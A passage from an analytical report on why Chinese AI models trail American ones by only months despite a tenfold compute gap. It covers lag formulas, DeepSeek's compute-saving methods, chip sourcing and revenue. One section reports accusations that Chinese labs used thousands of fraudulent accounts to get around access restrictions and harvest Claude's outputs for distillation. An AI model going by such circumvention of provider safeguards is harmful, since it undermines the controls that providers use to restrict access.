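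Scale-dependent gains also make the yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each word, and then trains larger models every year. The design's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The comparison with the LSTM counts growth in compute twice, because it also treats that growth as progress in algorithms.

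This puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage only on newer methods that need more compute than they have. They have had the Transformer and the Chinchilla result as long as everyone else, and they train far above the scale at which those methods start to help.

### The compute cost of finding new methods

A developer that wants to make up for a chip shortage with better algorithms needs chips to develop them. Methods that work well in a small test often fail in a large run, and the reverse can happen as well. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, was less than a third as large at the easy target as at the harder one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hold back the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

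The way companies use compute fits this view. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI companies use for development goes to experiments rather than the final training run. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu, which could in principle save compute by copying what others have already tested. Many of the most important inventions, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had more compute than almost anyone.

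A company with little compute, however, has a strong reason to look for savings, and it loses less when a gamble on a small training run fails. DeepSeek has published several original methods for saving compute. Improvements in data may also be easier to test on small models than new network designs are. But companies with more compute can usually adopt a published method, so the inventor's advantage may not last long.

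### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Suppose that effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows g-fold a year at the leading developer. A follower uses equally good methods but has R times less compute. Its best model today then matches what the leader could make when the leader's effective compute was R times smaller. If that was t years ago, g^t = R, so

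lag in months = 12 × ln R / ln g.

With a tenfold gap in compute, training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, g is 13.5 and

12 × ln 10 / ln 13.5 ≈ 11 months.

If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, g would be 7.5 and the lag about 14 months. Growth could realistically slow to that rate, because training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year and new chip capacity only 2.5-fold.

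Running the formula backward turns a lag into a compute gap:

R = g^(lag / 12).

At g = 13.5, a three-month lag implies a gap of 1.9 times, and a seven-month lag implies a gap of 4.6 times. China's observed lags on general tests are roughly in this range, which looks too short for a country with a tenth of the compute. Either Chinese developers use their compute two to five times as efficiently as American ones, or something in the calculation is wrong.

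The growth rate may be what is wrong. The 2025 study of model families allows a direct estimate of g that does not require separating algorithms from compute. The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year in total. Since 0.168 units correspond to one factor of e in compute,

g = e^(0.55 / 0.168) ≈ 26.

At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute causes a lag of about eight months. The sevenfold gap in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate causes a lag of seven months, the same as the average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, so that average can be explained without a Chinese advantage in software. The match is partly luck, because the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 slopes give a range for g from about 16, where a tenfold gap causes a lag of ten months, to about 98, where it causes a lag of six.

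The table gives the predicted lag in months for three compute gaps. The last column combines fivefold growth in compute with Ho's guess of tenfold progress in software.

| Compute gap | g = 7.5 | g = 13.5 | g = 26 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (ByteDance Seed and OpenAI) | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 times (top five developers in each country) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| 50 times (DeepSeek and OpenAI) | 23 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

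DeepSeek is the hardest case to explain. Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed at its release range from two to eight months, but every growth rate in the table gives a lag of at least a year. A higher g may explain China's overall lag, but it doesn't explain the lag of its smallest leading developers.

### Which assumptions are wrong?

The formula assumes that both sides spend an equal share of their compute on developing models, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading AI firms combined, so they probably need a larger share of their chips to serve customers. If the American developers use half as large a share for development as the Chinese developers do, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a fivefold gap in development compute. At g = 13.5, the predicted lag falls from 11 months to 7. National totals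 are even less suitable for the formula, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that organizations other than the top developers hold much of the world's compute.

The next most doubtful assumption is that methods are equal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on one broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training compute, release date, developer and other factors. Developers differed in efficiency by up to 61-fold. After adjusting for developer and release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The methods available to everyone improved 7.5-fold over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year.

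Chinese developers do not stand out in these results. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer. The published coefficients imply that Alibaba's Qwen was about 7 times as efficient as the same baseline and OpenAI about 10 times, although OpenAI's margin of error includes no advantage. The study left out reasoning models, so it does not show whether Chinese developers have since become unusually efficient.

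Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but the exact share is less certain than that range suggests. It rests on a 5,000-fold rise in compute in less than two years, from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 was the best early model in their data, but GPT-4 was already better and had used about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess. Compute remained the largest factor when they excluded such guesses.

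Growth has not been steady either. In the same study, all of the 7.5-fold shared improvement came before the middle of 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) found that the best ECI score rose faster after April 2024, by about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. An eight-point gap meant a lag of 12 months at the old pace and little more than six at the new one, so China's lag in months could have nearly halved without China gaining any points on the United States.

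Growth in training compute may also slow. Developers have made their largest training runs 40% longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and developers would reach that limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. Slower growth would lengthen the lag even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

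Scale-dependent methods break the formula in another way, because they make the follower's methods worse in practice even when it knows everything the leader knows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version:

effective compute = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. A developer with too little compute to use the best algorithms gets only T × T, so a tenfold shortage of chips becomes a hundredfold shortage of effective compute. If the leader is also limited by compute, its effective compute grows with the square of T as well, and the squares cancel:

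lag = 12 × ln 10² / ln 5² = 12 × ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 17 months.

This 17-month lag is the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now, and better algorithms do not shorten it. The observed lags are far shorter, which is evidence that recent progress has not been of this extreme kind, or that distillation has helped followers.

### Can anyone observe software catching up?

Analysts infer the efficiency of a country's algorithms from whatever part of its results compute does not explain, so every error in the compute figures carries over into the efficiency estimate. That unexplained part can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was nearly seven months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, while OpenAI's GPT-5, which was close to the top of the ECI at the time, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times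 as much.

Its apparent advantage in efficiency is the compute gap divided by the gap that the lag implies:

- at g = 13.5: 15.7 / 4.3 ≈ 3.7 times
- at g = 26: 15.7 / 6.2 ≈ 2.5 times
- at g = 50: 15.7 / 8.9 ≈ 1.8 times.

Moonshot's software looks twice as good under one assumption about growth as under another, and the evidence does not show which is right. The compute figure for GPT-5 is also speculative. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 and was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Comparing Kimi with Grok 4 instead would widen the compute gap to about 120 times and increase Moonshot's apparent advantage. If Moonshot trained on an American company's outputs, part of that advantage comes from American compute that the estimate for Kimi leaves out.

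Patel and Han's work shows that controlled experiments can separate the effects of methods from those of compute. A laboratory could train one model with a Chinese recipe and another with an American one, using the same data budget and number of operations, and compare the results. Chinese companies publish enough for a reasonable attempt at reproducing their recipes, but the leading American companies do not. A test at an affordable scale might also miss gains that appear only in large models.

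Progress within China is easier to see. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139 on the ECI with about 4.0 × 10²⁴ training operations, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 ten months later with almost the same amount. Chinese developers learned to get more from a fixed amount of training compute, whether through their own methods, better data or distillation. American scores rose by about nine points in roughly the same period, from o3-mini to GPT-5 Pro, but OpenAI has not said how much compute either model took, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese software improved faster than American software.

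## How did Chinese developers come close with less compute?

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders by building models that need less compute and, to a disputed extent, by training them on the outputs of American models. They also train largely on Nvidia chips, and public tests make their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are. Together these factors are enough to explain the short lag without assuming that Chinese algorithms are better than American ones, and there is little evidence that they are.

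### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V3, because the company published a detailed technical report with the model in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 divides most of its layers into 256 small networks called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert is always on. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

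6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used them all would also be more capable.

Google researchers had published the basic idea years earlier. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts and found a better way to spread work evenly among them. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse. DeepSeek instead relied mostly on adjusting each expert's chance of selection during training.

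V3 also saves memory. To produce each new token, a model uses numbers it has stored for all the earlier ones. In a model of V3's shape, standard attention (the part of the network that uses these numbers) would store 32,768 of them per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576, which is 57 times fewer, but only about 3.6 times fewer than in a common design of the time that already shared stored numbers. The technique does little to reduce the arithmetic of pre-training, but it makes the model much cheaper to run. This also helps in reinforcement learning, where the model generates huge numbers of attempted answers.

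The third saving came from doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's chips multiply twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With so few bits, when numbers share a scale, one unusually large value can cause the others to be rounded to almost nothing, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also added up the results at higher precision and left the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

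Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, used all its parameters for every token and took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. But Meta was probably not the most efficient American developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. Amodei supports export controls, and outsiders can't check his comparison because Anthropic has not published the compute figures.

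### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek reported the following chip-hours for V3, all on Nvidia's H800:

- pre-training: 2,664,000
- extending the model to longer texts: 119,000
- post-training: 5,000.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2,788,000 GPU hours comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The cluster's 2,048 H800s would have cost roughly $60 million at $30,000 each. Experiments usually take more compute than the final run, so the full bill was probably several times $5.6 million even before counting salaries, data and chip purchases.

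The figure is plausible. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is 35% of its rated 16-bit speed and 17% of its 8-bit speed, neither of them suspiciously high. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 had taken another 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000, again for the training alone.

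News reports in November 2025 gave a similar figure, $4.6 million, for the training cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot staff said on Reddit that the figure wasn't official and that the cost was hard to state because a major part of it was research and experiments.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two models. The sizes below come from the report, and the operation counts come from the same formula as before.

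| Model | Parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3. Even before post-training, it beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, so DeepSeek's methods had improved. V4-Pro is the stronger model, but it took three times as much compute as V3, so part of DeepSeek's progress came from using more compute.

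The largest change in V4 is in how it handles long texts. Some layers merge the stored numbers for every few tokens into one entry, then use only the entries most relevant to the current token. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry but use all the entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory. The saving is much smaller on short texts, where processing earlier tokens is a minor part of the computation.

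DeepSeek also made V4 less dependent on fast links between chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. V4's software processes the experts in small groups, so that the chips calculate for one group while the data for the next is arriving. It ran general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that does not combine the steps in this way. This is especially useful in China, because the H800 has slower links than the H100.

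Moonshot chose to make Kimi K3 large. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which draws on the configuration Moonshot released, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion at a time, with 16 of 896 experts active. Only 24 of its 93 layers store data for every earlier token. The other 69 keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text is. Moonshot had already used this arrangement of layers in Kimi Linear, which has one fifty-eighth as many parameters, so a developer short of chips could test the idea with little compute.

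K3 came closer to the American frontier than earlier Kimi models partly because Moonshot used far more compute, a large amount by Chinese standards. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion, so it needs more than three times the compute for each token of training text. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, five times Epoch AI's estimate for K2 Thinking.

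### Methods travel both ways

Chinese developers learn a great deal from American research, and vice versa. In 2024, for example, the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot adapted it to large models and reported in early 2025 that it needed about half as much compute as the standard procedure. DeepSeek then used Muon to train most of V4. The V4 report also credits OpenAI, among others, for a small trick in the model's attention layers.

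In the other direction, Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that the American company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Chinese developers also publish more than the leading American ones, so publication probably helps the Americans at least as much and can't explain how China keeps up.

Knowing that something is possible helps a follower. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI gives a similar example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it, three months in Epoch AI's example, and the leader would make further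 progress in that time.

### The distillation accusations of 2026

Companies routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, trained separate V4 specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models, whose terms of service forbid it.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A longer account followed in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The two give these counts:

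| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before late February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | before late February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before late February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
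| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Anthropic based the February attributions on network addresses, account details and information from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and others pointed to specific DeepSeek researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In the September report, Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude's written reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

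Anthropic's claims are specific, but it has not published the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The counts are also a poor measure of how much training data the companies got. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but perhaps not all. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up material it had already collected. The counts also leave out any requests that Anthropic did not detect and any made to other companies' models.

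The US government has made the same accusation. A White House memo in April described "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, and in July the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's claims of using little compute for R1 were false because of it.

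The charge about Kimi K3 is less damaging than it sounds, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, but it must have done most of the pre-training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable went on sale. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of requests went to older Opus models.

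### Replies from China and from American companies

DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation of distillation in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training text came from the web and included some AI-written pages. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

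China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including Americans, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson's defense of the technique is fair, but it leaves the charge of fraudulent accounts unanswered.

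American companies are divided. In July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter in which he, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asked officials not to confuse normal model development with unauthorized copying. Caixin Global quotes a Chinese legal specialist who thinks the American developers chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### How much does distillation help?

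Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models in the United States, doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. His own team's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage. Even so, answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's.

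Lambert wrote this in February, when the largest known campaign was a small fraction of the size of Alibaba's. At his figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That may be far too high, since the September advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests much shorter exchanges. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have about 150 billion tokens, over seven times the Olmo 3 set.

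Experiments with open models suggest that training on a stronger model's answers can greatly improve narrow skills. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's answers, and it then scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1. Epoch AI calculates that matching such results with more pre-training would have taken several times as much compute for science questions and hundreds of times or more for mathematics. The gains are smaller for smaller models and broader tests. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% on the science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

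Epoch AI's tentative guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If it narrowed the gap threefold, and effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year, the predicted lag would fall from 11 months to

12 × ln(10 / 3) / ln 13.5 ≈ 5.5 months.

That is close to Kimi K3's lag on the ECI, so distillation could account for all of China's apparent efficiency advantage. But the calculation rests on a rough guess, so distillation could also account for only a small part of it.

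The White House also said in its memo that distilled models do well on selected tests but do not match the original model's full performance. Lebovic (2026) objected in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both can be right, because a developer can combine distillation with its own training.

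New safeguards may provide better evidence of how much distillation mattered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in October its defenses had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If distillation was as important as the US agencies believe, Chinese models that began post-training after the autumn should fall further behind. The American lead widened in November, but American models were also improving unusually fast, so the wider lead doesn't settle the question.

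### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

Nearly all the well-known Chinese models whose developers have named their hardware were trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, and Moonshot has said it uses them too. Smuggled and rented chips have added to the supply, but they don't explain how Chinese developers manage with a tenth of the compute, because that estimate already counts the chips they can use abroad.

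News reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* said that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Huawei claimed only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Before the release, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which it could not legally have bought.

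Huawei had a strong incentive to claim as much as it could, so its statement is probably close to the upper limit of what Ascend chips contributed. By the formula above, V4-Flash accounts for a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute. Even if Ascend chips had done all of Flash's training, other chips could have done the remaining four-fifths.

Details in the technical report also make it very probable that DeepSeek did much of the computing on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping communication and calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but released only the Nvidia version. Its explanation of how it made training exactly repeatable refers to the processing units in Nvidia's chips and describes replacing one of Nvidia's software libraries. The report contains no evidence for the official's more serious claim about banned chips, which rests on one anonymous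 source.

A group that includes Huawei has since post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the work. This is progress after DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips, but post-training starts from a model that has already been pre-trained and usually takes much less compute than pre-training.

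### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and that it planned to fix this by using more. Moonshot's staff said on Reddit that their chips were worse than American ones and fewer in number, but "we put every card to good use".

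Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, spoke at the same Beijing conference in January 2026 where Zhipu's Tang Jie warned that the gap might be widening. Lin thought American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and put much of it into research on the next generation of models. He said serving customers took up most of Alibaba's resources. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

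Companies that want looser export controls or more government money have a motive to complain about chips. But Lin, like Tang, admitted weakness in front of customers, which makes him more believable.

### Fewer customers and easier tests

Lin's remark casts doubt on another common explanation of the short lag, that Chinese developers have fewer users to serve and can put a larger share of their chips into training. But the explanation does fit DeepSeek. In March 2025, when R1 was at the height of its fame, DeepSeek reported that it was serving all its users with an average of about 1,800 H800s, fewer than it had used to train V3. At night, when demand fell, it moved some of those chips to research and training. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. If that was right, serving users took less than 4% of them.

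DeepSeek's shortage of chips is less of an obstacle to a single training run than to running experiments beforehand and serving the model afterward. At V3's speed per chip, pre-training V4-Pro would take 7.9 million H800-hours. DeepSeek's current stock, which Pilz and Khan estimate is equivalent to 88,000 H100s, could do that in about four days if nothing else ran on it.

By Lin's account, the explanation does not fit Alibaba. It probably does not fit ByteDance either, which also needs its chips for recommending videos. It therefore helps explain DeepSeek, the hardest case, more than it helps explain China's progress as a whole.

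Chinese developers also seem to concentrate on what public tests measure. Lambert says that they approach benchmarks differently, because a newcomer needs good scores to get noticed, and that this makes them look a bit closer than they are. The effect is large in the LessWrong comparison of open models, most of them Chinese. With a tenfold gap in compute and effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, its lags imply very different levels of efficiency:

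- public tests (4 to 6 months behind): Chinese developers get 2.7 to 4.2 times as much from each operation as American ones
- private tests (8 to 10 months behind): 1.1 to 1.8 times as much.

On private tests, then, there is little left to explain, and even a modest benefit from distillation would cover it.

### Are Chinese algorithms better?

The evidence best fits rough equality between Chinese and US algorithms. In mid-2024 Chinese algorithms were probably behind. Liang estimated then that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with a factor of two due to weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two due to poorer use of data. Mertens and colleagues found no special Chinese advantage in models released up to early 2025.

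OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, allows one of the few direct comparisons. OpenAI disclosed that training it took 2.1 million H100-hours. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together took 2.9 million hours on the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. On the Artificial Analysis index, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as a May 2025 update of R1, but DeepSeek did not disclose how many more hours that update took. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss-120b was a mixture of experts. It had 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters active and stored most of its parameters in about 4 bits each. OpenAI was thus using much the same methods of saving compute as DeepSeek and getting similar results with slightly less of it. But OpenAI had seven more months of published research to draw on than DeepSeek had for the original R1, and it could learn freely from its own stronger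 models.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and neither was OpenAI's best work. The leading American companies could have methods well ahead of anything in the V4 report, and outsiders would see only high scores from a large but unknown amount of compute. These companies could also be using compute wastefully because they have so much of it.

Chinese developers' strongest claim to a lead is in running models on very long texts with little memory. DeepSeek and Moonshot have each published designs that cut memory use severalfold, then deployed them in large models. But the comparison covers only published American work, and Google was already offering a model that could read a million tokens in 2024 without explaining how it did so.

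## What does a larger stock of compute still buy?

According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. The rest serves customers and runs experiments, so a tenfold lead in chips can be useful even if it puts American models only months ahead. There is good evidence that a shortage of chips limits how many users Chinese developers can serve. More chips plausibly also make American research faster, but there is little evidence of this from the past two years.

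### More copies of the same model

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run copies on as many chips as it has. If a chip produces 1,500 tokens a second and a working AI agent uses 50 a second, each chip can run 30 agents, so 100,000 chips can run 3 million agents and a million chips can run 30 million. Training does not scale this way, because ten times the compute still produces only one model, though a somewhat better one.

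ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares AI agents to remote colleagues you never meet. A country with ten times as much compute can run about ten times as many agents, in fields from drug discovery to AI research.

Parrack, who wrote for the research group Forethought in October 2026, starts from a national lead of nine to one and treats it as a minimum. Suppose that China put half its compute into research and the United States put in the same amount. Counting China's total compute as 1, the ratio of what each country had left for running agents would be

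(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

That works only if American developers match China's research effort as a group. They compete with each other, so each may want to match it alone. If five of them did, the ratio would be (9 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 13.

Rated speed is also a poor guide to how many agents a country can run. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Pilz and Khan put the American lead at only 6.2 to 1. Chinese developers have also worked hard to reduce the compute needed to run their models, so a Chinese agent may need less of it for the same task. But if a task is too long or too hard for the weaker model, running nine more copies may not help.

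Measured in time, the lead in compute is longer than the lead in models. If China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world, it would reach the present American level in

ln 9 / ln 2.6 ≈ 2.3 years.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead in compute with a lead of only one to two years. That implies growth of three- to tenfold a year, which fits the growth in training compute better than the growth in the stock of chips.

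### Kimi K3 and the limits of Moonshot's servers

On July 19, 2026, three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions to consumers. According to the company's statement, published by 杨 (2026) in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and come close to the limit of its clusters. Moonshot kept its compute for existing subscribers and promised to reopen sales in stages as more capacity arrived. It also planned to sell its coding service separately so that it could match compute to customers more closely. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*.

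Sudden success can strain any company, and American developers ration their models too. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for heavy users of Claude in August 2025. But Moonshot had to turn away new customers altogether, just when people around the world wanted to buy its model.

Moonshot found a partial way around the shortage by releasing K3's parameters on July 27, so that companies with more chips could serve the model themselves. The license requires hosting businesses with annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3. Even at 30%, most of the money would go to the owners of the chips.

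### A tenth of the revenue

Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026, which 张 relays, put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. The six leading Chinese firms earned about $11 billion between them:

- ByteDance: $4 billion
- Alibaba: $2.4 billion
- Zhipu: $1.8 billion
- Moonshot: $1 billion
- DeepSeek: $1 billion
- MiniMax: $0.8 billion.

All these figures are recent monthly revenue projected over a year. Those for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models, so they exclude any revenue AI adds to advertising and shopping. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports a similar total from Rhodium Group, $10.7 billion for seven firms. The two counts are probably not independent, since they give the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba. They differ on DeepSeek, for which China Money Network's *Chinese AI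 Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports a Rhodium estimate of only $500 million.

A shortage of chips explains only part of the tenfold gap in revenue, even though the gap in compute is also tenfold. Chinese firms have plenty of users, with about 380 million a month on ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. Chinese users are also about as willing to pay, at least at MiniMax, where about 6% did in 2025, compared with about 5% at ChatGPT. But they pay less. A subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs about $12 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus.

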